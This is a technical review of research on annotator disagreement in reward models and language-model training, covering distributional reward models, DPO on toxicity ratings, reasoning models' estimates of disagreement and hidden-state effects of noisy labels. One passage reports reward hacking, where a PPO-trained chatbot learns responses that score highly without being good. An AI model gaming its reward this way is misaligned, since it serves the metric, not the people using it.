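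The reward is usually a linear function of the last hidden state, r = w·h, so the reward margin between two responses depends only on how far apart their hidden states lie along w. Training therefore does not push the model to represent disagreement about a pair in any other direction. The hidden states may already contain information about disagreement from pretraining, and nothing in the loss specifically removes it.

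### Reward models on contested pairs

In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, dating from 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models give smaller margins to contested pairs of responses. They obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators). They counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

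They also examined samples of contested pairs for possible causes, allowing several per pair. The most common was the length or detail of the responses, which was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24%, respectively. Disagreement about refusals was common only in MultiPref, where both responses refused but in different ways in 20% of the sample, and one refused while the other complied in another 5%. Results on these datasets are therefore mostly about stylistic preferences.

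Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well each model identified contested pairs. For the Bradley-Terry models, they treated a smaller margin as a prediction of disagreement.

| Reward model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, AUROC | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, AUROC |
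|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five scores | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than chance, even when trained on every annotator's label. In theory, this training should shrink the margin for contested pairs in the training set. For the margin to shrink on a new pair, the model has to predict disagreement from the text, and these models' margins evidently did not reflect such predictions. A released 70-billion-parameter reward model scored only 0.400 on MultiPref.

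The two models in the lower rows predict a distribution for each response. The mean-and-variance model treats the reward as a bell curve. An annotator's preference between response A and response B depends on the difference between draws from their two curves. A difference within 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a strong preference. A pair looks contested if the two means are close relative to the spread of the curves. The other model predicts how many annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5, and flags the response if both 1 and 5 are likely. These methods raised AUROC by up to about 0.16, with almost no change in accuracy. At the best AUROC, a contested pair ranks above an agreed one only 65% of the time.

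Later work by Fang and colleagues identified a problem with the mean-and-variance approach. If one model gives A and B means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 1, and another gives them means of 20 and 0 with standard deviations of 10, both predict that 92% of people prefer A. Preferences alone therefore can't fix the scale of the variance. Fang and colleagues added two labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores for the probabilities of exceeding them, then

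$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

where r is the mean reward and s its standard deviation. For example, with thresholds at −1 and 1, probabilities of 84% and 50% imply a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.

Two linear heads on the same hidden state predict the mean and the variance, so disagreement gets its own direction. Without the extra labels, the estimated means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, which suggests that the two directions carried much the same information. The extra labels weakened the correlation, but they came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, so the learned variance may partly reflect how unpredictable those scores are rather than how much people disagree.

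Fang and colleagues also compared majority and soft labels in ordinary Bradley-Terry models. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was more accurate on one benchmark (75.9% against 71.7%), but its predicted probabilities were much worse on another (a mean squared error of 0.295 against 0.236). The two models were about equally good at picking the best of several responses. When each model was used as the reward for PPO, the chatbot trained with the majority-label model soon got worse, as judged by a stronger reward model. Fang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a chatbot learns to produce responses that earn a high reward without being good.

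A bell curve has one peak, so it poorly represents ratings from two opposed groups of annotators. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that can predict distributions with several peaks. It does so more often for responses on which HelpSteer2 annotators disagreed more. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains an ensemble of reward models so that the share preferring a response approximates the share of annotators who prefer it.

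### Five ways to handle disagreement about toxicity

A reward model's errors matter mainly because they affect the chatbot. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how different ways of handling disagreement change a tuned language model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. They collected 27,375 ratings of 1,761 distinct items, with an average of 3.1 raters per item. Raters disagreed about 85.3% of the items, averaged across the five scales.

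Ali and colleagues tuned seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all "uncensored" versions without the usual safety training. They used low-rank adaptation and the DPO loss

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(s(y^+)-s(y^-)\big),\qquad s(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where y⁺ is the response with the better rating, y⁻ is the other response, π is the model in training and π_ref is the original model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the tuned models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1. In a check of 50 responses, its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time. The table gives the average change from the untuned models, with the number of toxicity labels that each method leaves.

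| Treatment of disagreement | Toxicity labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest category | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's label | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, since keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. But keeping all ratings also left about three times as many labels as majority vote, and about twenty times as many as full consensus, which discards every contested item. A model trained on much less data will usually change less, whatever the labels are. Ali and colleagues report neither a comparison with training sets of equal size nor the number of DPO pairs that each method produced. The weak result for full consensus and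 the advantage over majority vote could therefore reflect the amount of data rather than the value of contested items.

Averages and majority vote are easier to compare because both give one label to each of the same 1,761 items, so the number of items can't explain why averages did better. The number of usable pairs may still have differed, because two responses with equal ratings provide no preference.

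A more likely explanation is that majority vote works badly with three raters and five categories. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 5, there is no majority, and breaking the tie at random amounts to picking one rater. The same happens when an item has only two raters and they disagree. This would explain why majority vote did little better than one rater's label. An average is less noisy because it uses all three ratings, but it hides disagreement. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 produce the same label as three ratings of 3. Training on averages gave results close to those from training on every rating, and the difference was not statistically clear. The experiment therefore supports using every rating, but it doesn't show that the model benefits from learning that people disagreed.

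DPO may add its own noise. Each participant rated five randomly chosen items, so few people would have rated two responses to the same prompt. If a preference pair combines ratings from different people, a response can lose only because its rater was stricter. Averaging ratings would reduce this error too.

A separate experiment tuned each demographic group's model on the same number of ratings to control for dataset size. Models tuned on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than models tuned on men's, by 0.035. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. If men were more lenient by a constant amount, both groups' ratings would give DPO nearly the same preference pairs. The difference between the models therefore suggests that men and women ranked some responses differently, but the evidence is weak because the two groups may have rated different items and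 agreement within each group was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38).

The training algorithm affected the results more than the labels did. When Ali and colleagues trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020, so the ranking of the five treatments may not hold for other algorithms.

### Side effects on other tasks

Tuning on one kind of judgement can change how a model performs on others. In the study by Ali and colleagues, models tuned only on ratings of emotional awareness also became less toxic, by about 0.146, which is almost as large as the effect of majority labels for toxicity itself. Perhaps the two concepts overlap in the models' hidden states, so that training on one changes the other. But the data alone could also explain this result. Only 20.8% of the responses that participants rated emotionally aware were also rated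 toxic, so a model that imitates the preferred responses will usually imitate less toxic ones.

The treatment of disagreement also affected one model's general knowledge. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 gained 2.5 percentage points after training on all toxicity ratings, but lost 3.6 with majority labels and 5.5 with full consensus. The other six models showed no consistent pattern, and each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

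Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, examined side effects more directly, using survey answers instead of judgements of harm. Jo trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 70% of 1,506 political questions, with soft labels that gave the share of Americans who chose each answer. The mean Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on unseen questions after tuning.

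Much of this gain may have come from lower confidence. Dividing the original model's scores by one well-chosen constant reduced the distance to 0.17 without any training. With a separate constant for each question, chosen using the public's answers, it fell to 0.11. Neither adjustment can change how the model ranks the options, so the tuned model's distance of 0.13 doesn't show that its ranking improved. Training on one topic, such as COVID-19, almost always brought answers on other topics closer to the public's too. Jo attributes this to connections between the topics, but a general drop in confidence could also contribute.

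Tuning on opinions lowered accuracy on most of the MMLU topics that Jo displays and made the model's answers less certain. Lower confidence alone can't explain the loss of accuracy, so something else must have changed. For example, the model could have started to prefer certain answer letters, which would require no change in how it represents the questions.

Jo also tuned the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud* and the short answers that 100 people gave to each. This improved its MMLU scores but harmed its creative writing. The tuned model ended about one in three stories too early, and it typically gave the setup of a joke without the punchline. Jo attributes the shorter answers to the model learning to produce the end-of-response marker after a few words. Making that marker more likely would cut off stories even if the model's concepts of stories and jokes were intact.

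Such side effects are a reason to examine a model's internals, but they don't prove that its internal concepts changed. All of a language model's answers pass through the same readout, so a change there can affect tasks unrelated to the training data. One could block the end marker for the first hundred words and see whether the stories return to normal. If they don't, the next step would be to compare hidden states before and after tuning. The marker doesn't seem to explain all of the damage, since the tuned model also wrote more stories about a girl in a village.

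### Reasoning models and contested items

Many recent language models are also trained on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), teaches models to reason at length towards a single correct answer. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models are worse at predicting disagreement. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models with RLHF models built on the same base models, in five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. Each model estimated the share of annotators who would give an item a particular label. The datasets covered hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot responses.

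On strongly contested items, where between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority, the reasoning models came closer to the true share than the RLHF models in 18% of 50 matched comparisons. On randomly chosen items, they came closer in 62%. They were better at identifying which random items had more disagreement in 40% of comparisons, which is not a significant difference.

More extreme estimates could explain both results, since they reduce error when annotators agree and increase it when they don't. Always answering 50% would give an error of at most 0.17 on the strongly contested items. Averaged over model sizes, the reasoning models (0.22 to 0.29) and the RLHF models that reasoned step by step before answering (0.19 to 0.28) both had larger errors than that. There is therefore strong evidence that RLVR makes models worse at predicting the size of the split on contested items,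 but only weak evidence that it makes them worse at recognising which items are contested.

Reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause. Asking the RLHF models to reason step by step improved their estimates on contested items in 70% of comparisons, while having the reasoning models reason for longer rarely helped. Ni and colleagues read the models' reasoning on 40 items where the two kinds of model gave different predictions. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model's text focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the RLHF model's text discussed annotators' different backgrounds.

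These comparisons are between sibling models rather than one model before and after RLVR. The four smaller reasoning models also learned by imitating the outputs of the largest, so they differ from their siblings in more than the type of reward. RLVR may also change a model's answers without changing its internal concepts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that, in arithmetic, RLVR improved behaviour by changing the final output distribution rather than the internal representations of reasoning errors.

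Small models trained on human labels often did better than either kind of large model. On random items, DeBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, predicted disagreement about hate speech better than any of the language models. But it almost completely failed to predict which helpfulness ratings were contested, with a correlation of 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best language model.

### Matching confidence to the vote

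A model can also learn to state how divided people are. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.1, to give a label, a short explanation and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. The tasks were detecting sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, and each item had three to six annotators.

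In the first stage, their method reduces the influence of contested labels. The loss on the label is weighted by C − 0.4, where C is the share of annotators who chose the majority label, so a unanimous item has a weight of 0.6 and an item with a 3–2 split has a weight of 0.2. The weight on the explanation rises with disagreement, so from contested items the model mainly learns to describe what people might disagree about. The second stage uses GRPO to reward good explanations and a confidence close to the vote share. For a 3–2 item, a confidence of 0.6 in the majority label earns the full reward for confidence, while 0.95 loses 0.35 of it.

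On offensiveness, Qwen-3's average distance from the annotators' vote was 0.196 after ordinary training on majority labels, 0.173 after adding explanations and confidence scores to the training data, and 0.160 with the full method. Accuracy rose from 81.7% with ordinary training to 83.6% with the full method. The ordinary model is a weak baseline because it had to state a confidence at test time without having been trained to do so.

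The skill transferred only partly between tasks. Training on sarcasm reduced the distance on offensiveness from the untrained model's 0.269 to 0.228, an improvement, but it also lowered the correlation with the annotators' votes from 0.577 to 0.532. The model apparently learned a more suitable general level of confidence but did not get better at judging how annotators' votes varied between posts.

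Lu and colleagues also plotted Qwen-3's hidden states on the sarcasm test set with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a plane, keeping close neighbours together where possible. In the plots, training on majority labels separated sarcastic from ordinary responses more clearly and pulled items away from the boundary between the classes. With the new method, contested items more often lay near the boundary and agreed items farther inside each class. The theory of neural collapse would predict a similar pattern for the two kinds of target. But t-SNE can distort distances and the gaps between groups, and the plots don't measure how well the hidden states separate contested from agreed items.

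## What changes inside networks trained on conflicting labels

No published study appears to have compared the hidden states of models trained on majority labels with those of matched models trained on soft or per-annotator labels for harm, toxicity or truth. Muhumuza and colleagues had three suitable HateXplain classifiers but compared only their predictions, and Bazaid and Zubiaga did the same for sexism. Lu and colleagues plotted hidden states, but in work on sarcasm.

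The evidence about what changes inside these networks is therefore indirect. Some of it comes from image classifiers trained on real human disagreement, but most comes from language models trained on labels that researchers deliberately corrupted.

### Same predictions, different curvature

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, where each photograph has a distribution of human labels. They compared soft labels with sampled labels, drawing one label per image from its distribution at the start of every pass through the data. On average, the two methods update the network in the same direction, as the derivation in the theory section shows. In a third version, they trained the network on each image's recorded votes one at a time in a fixed order. As a control, they shuffled the distributions so that each image received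 another image's.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Cross-entropy against the annotators | Top Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 86.9% | 0.510 | 242.2 |
| Sampled each pass | 87.0% | 0.505 | 104.9 |
| Recorded votes in a fixed order | 87.1% | 0.494 | 103.8 |
| Sampled from shuffled distributions | 12.0% | 2.297 | 18.4 |

Networks trained on soft labels, sampled labels, or recorded votes in a fixed order made nearly equally good predictions, and all did better than training on the majority vote, which gave a cross-entropy of 0.728. But they differed in curvature, measured by the top eigenvalue λ of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's weights. This eigenvalue was more than twice as large after training on soft labels as after training on sampled labels. Near a minimum, moving the weights a small distance ε in the direction of greatest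 curvature raises the loss by about ½λε², so the same move raises the loss more than twice as much after training on soft labels. The randomness of sampling doesn't seem to explain the difference, because training on recorded votes in a fixed order led to the same low curvature.

Curvature describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, and it is only weak evidence of what a network represents. For example, a network with only two weights might have the hidden state *ax* and the output *bax*. Doubling *a* and halving *b* leaves every output unchanged and keeps the hidden states in the same order, but the loss becomes a quarter as curved along *a* and four times as curved along *b*. Two networks can therefore represent a concept equally well and have very different Hessians, the matrices that describe this curvature.

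The shuffled control also shows that low curvature doesn't indicate a better concept. It had by far the flattest loss surface but had learned almost nothing. Its cross-entropy of 2.297 is close to ln 10, or 2.303, the score of a network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh correctly conclude from the control that each image must keep its own distribution, but the drop to 12% is weak evidence that the pattern of disagreement in particular matters. Shuffling gives most images the distribution of an image from another class, so it changes the majority label as well as the pattern of disagreement. A better test would swap distributions only between images with the same majority label.

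The last hidden layers of networks trained from different random seeds had an average CKA of 0.920 with sampled labels and 0.887 with soft labels, so sampling made the representations slightly more reproducible. These scores compare networks trained by the same method, so they don't measure how much the representations differ between the two methods.

Another test moved the weights in a straight line from a soft-label network to its sampled-label counterpart. The loss rose by an average of 2.05 along the way, which suggests that the two networks lie in separate low-loss regions. They could still have the same features, because two networks with identical features lie in separate regions if their neurons are in a different order.

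How often the labels change matters more for the predictions. Cross-entropy was 0.503 when the researchers drew new labels on every pass, 0.546 when they kept them for five passes, and 0.669 when they kept them for 50. With five votes per image, sampled labels did slightly better than soft labels (0.560 against 0.586), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Text datasets often have just three votes per item, so how developers present them during training could matter there too, although nobody seems to have tested this on harm or toxicity data.

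### Flipped labels in three language models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares hidden states directly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion) on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. In each task, they corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training answers. For sentiment, they reversed the labels of Yelp reviews, so that a complaint about terrible food was labeled positive. For the other tasks, they replaced the correct answer or translation with an unrelated one.

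| Sentiment accuracy | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Typing errors and bad grammar in the reviews had almost no effect on accuracy, so the drop came from the labels. GPT-2's accuracy was 75.5% when labels were flipped on reviews chosen for their influence on the model, but 82.3% when the same number were flipped at random.

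A rate of 40% is extreme for human annotation. For a majority of three annotators to be wrong that often on a two-answer question, each would have to be wrong about 43% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. The 20% condition is more realistic, and two of the three models lost less than three points there.

The researchers compared each noisy model with a clean one, layer by layer. CKA was high in the early layers and generally fell towards the later ones, where the models carry more information about the task. Translation with Qwen2 was the exception. More flipped labels usually meant lower CKA. The differences are too large to be chance, since clean models trained from different seeds had a CKA of at least 0.890, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 for noisy models.

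The models may have had the same concept of sentiment despite these low scores. If 40% of labels are wrong at random, the best average prediction gives the right label a probability of 60%, which requires a score gap of only 0.41 between positive and negative. With clean labels, the gap keeps growing, so the two classes move far apart. Suppose the clean model's hidden states have a variance of 100 along the sentiment direction and 1 along each of 100 other, uncorrelated directions. If training on flipped labels reduces the variance along the sentiment direction to 4 and changes nothing else, CKA falls to 0.46, but a frozen probe still ranks the reviews in the same order.

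Probes can help distinguish these possibilities. The researchers fitted a new linear probe for sentiment at each layer of each model. For the other tasks, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to the hidden states of earlier layers. The clean and noisy models diverged most on sentiment with flipped labels. If a refitted probe performs worse on the noisy model, a changed readout can't be the only cause. But without a frozen probe, we can't tell whether the sentiment direction also changed.

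The researchers then split the test items into robust ones, whose predictions stayed the same after training on flipped labels, and vulnerable ones, whose predictions changed. For sentiment in Qwen2 with 40% flipped labels, final-layer CKA was 0.612 for robust items and 0.260 for vulnerable ones. Some of this gap comes from how they formed the groups, because a changed prediction usually requires a changed hidden state. The score for robust items is more informative because it shows that hidden states can shift considerably while predictions stay the same. In Llama-2's question answering, however, vulnerable items had slightly higher CKA than robust ones at several layers.

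Results also varied a lot between runs. With 40% of sentiment labels flipped, three further Llama-2 runs that differed only in their random seed ended at 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2% accuracy. Because the same amount of noise can leave one run unharmed and ruin another, anyone who compares majority and soft labels using a single pair of models could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Attention changed much less. In a transformer, attention weights determine how much each position draws on every other position. The researchers measured how far these weights moved and whether the most attended tokens kept their order. Flipped labels usually had the largest effect, but even that was small, and the order changed only marginally. They infer that noise mainly alters the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each position separately.

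Noisy labels can greatly reduce accuracy without changing a network's hidden states. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, kept three pretrained image networks frozen and trained only a linear readout on noisy labels. With 40% noise, restricting the readout to fewer directions in the hidden states improved accuracy by up to 36 points over the default. The default readout had evidently used the extra directions to fit the wrong labels. Linear probes are the same kind of classifier, so a probe trained on noisy labels can also perform badly even when the hidden states are fine. Carefully tuning the full readout improved accuracy even more, which is a reason to tune probes before interpreting their failures.

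### Correct sums beneath memorised wrong answers

Networks that have memorised wrong labels may still compute the right ones as an intermediate step. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks and gave 5% of the training items a wrong answer. The tasks were adding four-digit numbers and answering questions such as who the crush of Adam's mentor is, which requires finding the mentor first. By the end of training, the models reproduced nearly all the wrong training answers and still answered nearly all new questions correctly.

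The addition model learned the rule before it learned the exceptions. By step 4,000, it gave the correct sum for almost all the mislabelled items, although it had never seen those sums in training. At about step 5,000, it began to give the memorised wrong answers instead.

Du and colleagues used the logit lens on the mislabelled items to predict the first digit of the answer. At layer 2, it produced the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised wrong digit about 10% of the time. At layer 3, the final layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. For the questions about people, a linear probe at layer 5 identified the correct person more than 30% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The middle layers therefore contained correct results even when the output was wrong.

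A model can contain a result without using it, so Du and colleagues tested the effect of removing it. In the question about Adam, they erased the information that linear probes could use to identify the mentor. A model that simply looked up a stored answer wouldn't need that information. The erasure harmed correct answers to new questions more than memorised wrong answers, but it still made the wrong answers substantially less likely, especially at layer 2, so memorisation built on the ordinary computation.

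In the addition model, for example, one neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The model memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is actually 7564. The neuron's activation for this sum fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, while its overall pattern of responses remained largely the same. When Du and colleagues restored the earlier activations of whole feed-forward layers, the model lost much of its ability to give memorised answers but kept its ability to add.

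A hate speech classifier might behave similarly if it memorises a majority label that contradicts its existing representation of a post. A frozen probe could then still detect the old judgement in the middle layers but not in the last one. This is consistent with research on BERT by Tänzer and colleagues. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, they saw mislabelled items drift in the hidden states once memorisation began. But Du and colleagues used small models, simple rules and few errors. A contested post may not have a correct label in the way a sum has a correct answer, and almost half of HateXplain's training posts are contested. With so many, changing the general rule may reduce the loss more easily than memorising thousands of exceptions would.

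### Random flips and consistent differences

Random flips reduce a model's certainty but give it no reason to reorder items. Suppose a share p(x) of annotators would call post x hate, and a share ε of labels then flips at random. The expected share of hate labels becomes

$$\tilde p(x)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p(x)$$

As long as ε is below one half, this share rises with p(x), so a model that learned it perfectly would rank all posts as before and place the same ones above one half. With 40% of labels flipped, for example, shares of 95% and 70% become 59% and 54%.

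If the label flips depend on the post, they can change how posts rank by the share of annotators who call them hateful. Suppose 20% of annotators would normally call a quoted slur hateful, and 40% would call a direct insult without a slur hateful. If a third of annotators instead flag every slur, quoted or not, the share for the quoted slur rises to about 47%, while the insult stays at 40%. To reproduce the new order, the model has to give slurs more weight, which changes the concept direction.

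During training, a consistent minority view can also influence the shared representation much more than the same number of random slips. Across 900 similar posts, random pushes of equal size in either direction mostly cancel out and add up to roughly 30 times a single push, while pushes in the same direction add up to 900 times a single push. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a matching result by Zhu and colleagues, who found that BERT withstood synthetic label noise but lost considerable accuracy when realistic errors depended on the item.

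Some disagreement depends on the annotator as well as the post. For example, some annotators may flag quoted slurs while others don't. A model that receives only the text as input can learn at most how common this habit is, not which annotators have it.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared random and consistent labels, but for authorship instead of harm. The model had to classify German texts as written by a person or an AI. Laubrock fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 judgements about news texts. In one version the judgements were correct, in another they were random, and in a third they followed a stereotype that formal writing comes from an AI. The stereotyped judgements were correct exactly half the time, so they were no more accurate than random ones, but they were predictable from the text.

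The table shows d′, which measures how well the answers separate AI texts from human ones. It is 0 at chance and negative when a model tends to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. The highest value, 4.28, corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99.

| Test texts | No added judgements | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the training source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
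| Local newspaper | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Random labels left the answers close to chance on the newspaper and textbook texts. Stereotyped labels moved the answers on the two sets in opposite directions, as one would expect if formality is associated with AI authorship in one set and human authorship in the other. The shifts are modest and come from three training runs, but they illustrate how a model can learn different things from labels with the same error rate.

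Even correct labels made the answers about chat messages worse than chance. The features that distinguish AI from human news apparently point the other way in chats. Laubrock found that the answers followed a probe that had learned to separate AI from human news texts in the base model. A moderation model trained on one platform's labels could fail in the same way on another platform, if its readout follows an existing direction that no longer fits there.

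Inside the models, probes changed little at the positions of the text itself. Laubrock found a similar pattern in six released models by testing probes from the base version on the final version, and vice versa. At the text positions, this swap lowered d′ by at most 0.16 for chat messages, the only set of texts hard enough for the test to be informative. At the position where the model produces its answer, d′ fell by an average of between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network for the authorship texts. Post-training had thus mostly reorganised the states from which the model answers.

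The result may not hold for harm. A probe could read authorship almost as well from the average of the input word vectors as from deep layers, so it needs little more than vocabulary. Laubrock's low-rank adapters did not change those input vectors, so fine-tuning had little chance to remove the information at the text positions. A model has to combine words to tell a quoted slur from a direct one, and fine-tuning could change how it combines them.

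### Separate parameters for disagreement

Some models have dedicated parameters for differences between annotators, so in principle the shared text representation doesn't have to encode them. How well this works depends on where information about the annotator enters the network and which weights fine-tuning updates.

In a model with per-annotator heads, the annotator's identity matters only after the shared encoder, so the encoder produces the same hidden state for a post no matter which annotator's label is being predicted. Disagreement can still change the encoder, because training updates it using the errors from every head.

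Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, put the information in at the start. They gave each annotator a learned vector, as wide as the model's hidden state. They added it to the input vector of a special first token, whose final hidden state the classifier uses for its answer. The strength of the addition depends on the text:

$$\alpha_a=(W_sE_s)^{\top}(W_aE_a)$$

where E_s is the average of the text's input vectors, E_a is the annotator's vector, and W_s and W_a are learned matrices. They also tried a second kind of vector, which averages learned vectors for the labels that the annotator gave to other items. Either addition makes the model less than 1% larger.

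In this design, the annotator's vector passes through every layer and can affect the hidden states of all the words. The same post therefore has different hidden states for different annotators, and there is no separate, neutral representation of the text. One advantage is that researchers could run the same post with two annotators' vectors and subtract one set of hidden states from the other to see what the disagreement adds at each layer.

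The vectors helped more with emotions than with hate speech. On an emotion dataset, accuracy in predicting each annotator's label rose from about 63% to between 64% and 70%, depending on the model and the type of vector. On a hate speech dataset with 819 annotators, the vectors based on past labels added 0.4 to 1.6 points, while the annotators' own vectors lowered accuracy in four of six models. The hate speech dataset had only about 60 labels per annotator, which may have been too few to learn a useful vector for each person.

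In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) represented each demographic profile as a vector, so that annotators with the same profile share their data. Their model learns to place the profiles of annotators who agree close together and those of annotators who disagree far apart. It then joins the profile vector to the text embedding, which until then contains no demographic information, and passes both through two more layers. Zhang and Çöltekin don't say whether they froze the text encoder, but their learning rate of 0.01 suggests they did, since it is far higher than normal for fine-tuning BERT.

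On hate speech, the best model reached an F1 of 0.725 on individual annotators' labels, compared with 0.415 for a text-only model trained on majority labels. Most of this gap depends on the text encoder. With RoBERTa, the scores were 0.710 and 0.702, and with BERT they were 0.708 and 0.698. On toxicity, the advantage with those two encoders was larger, at 0.03 to 0.04.

Zhang and Çöltekin also found that an annotator's 50 nearest neighbours among the learned vectors had the same level of education as the annotator more than two and a half times as often as chance would predict. They take this as a sign that education is associated with judgements of hate and toxicity. But the model computes each vector from the annotator's demographic profile, so people with similar profiles would tend to have similar vectors even if the labels were random. The ratio therefore needs to be compared with the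 ratio from an untrained model.

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, offer the most complete separation. They first train a text-only model and then freeze it. A small add-on takes the frozen hidden state h and a vector e(d) for the annotator's demographics, and computes a correction to the scores:

$$z=z_{\text{text}}+\alpha\,g([h;e(d)]),\qquad \alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{u-\tau}{T}\right)$$

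Here u is the uncertainty of the text-only prediction, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even split. The setting τ determines the uncertainty at which the correction takes effect, and T determines how abruptly it does so. For example, with τ = 0.7 and T = 0.1, a post receives 95% of the correction if the text-only model gives it a 50% chance of being hateful, and 9% of the correction if the model gives it a 90% chance.

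The second stage doesn't change the text representation, but disagreement can still affect it through the first stage, which trains on every annotator's label and on soft labels. The add-on isolates only what demographics explain beyond what the first stage learns. It also can't capture much disagreement about a post that the text-only model classifies confidently, even if one group consistently dissents.

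With the encoder BERTweet, the add-on raised AUROC from 71.6% to 75.7% on the offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN, but only from 87.1% to 87.4% on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Cai and Zafarani also trained simpler classifiers on 1,400 random splits of that corpus. Demographics helped less when the training data contained more disagreement, with a correlation of −0.32 for three classes and −0.89 for two. Contested training items may thus make it harder to learn who disagrees about what, even though those items contain that information.

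### Attention to annotators' highlights

Muscato and colleagues provide the closest comparison of model internals for hate speech, but they compared attention, which they trained to match annotators' highlights. The hard version of this training used the words that most annotators had highlighted, while the soft version weighted each word by all the annotators' highlights.

The researchers treated the words each model attended to most as its rationale. They measured the overlap between two rationales as the number of words in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap between a hard and a soft model averaged 0.42 on HateXplain and 0.51 on a Portuguese dataset. By the same measure, annotators' highlights overlapped by 0.35 in English and 0.67 in Portuguese.

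Two annotators labeled one post about immigration and refugees as hate, and a third labeled it offensive. The hard model predicted hate, and its rationale was the same six words that one of the majority annotators had highlighted. The soft model predicted offensive, and it attended to those six words and three more, including "refugees" and "idiot". The third annotator had highlighted all three additional words. The soft model apparently kept the minority's evidence, but in this case it also predicted the minority's label.

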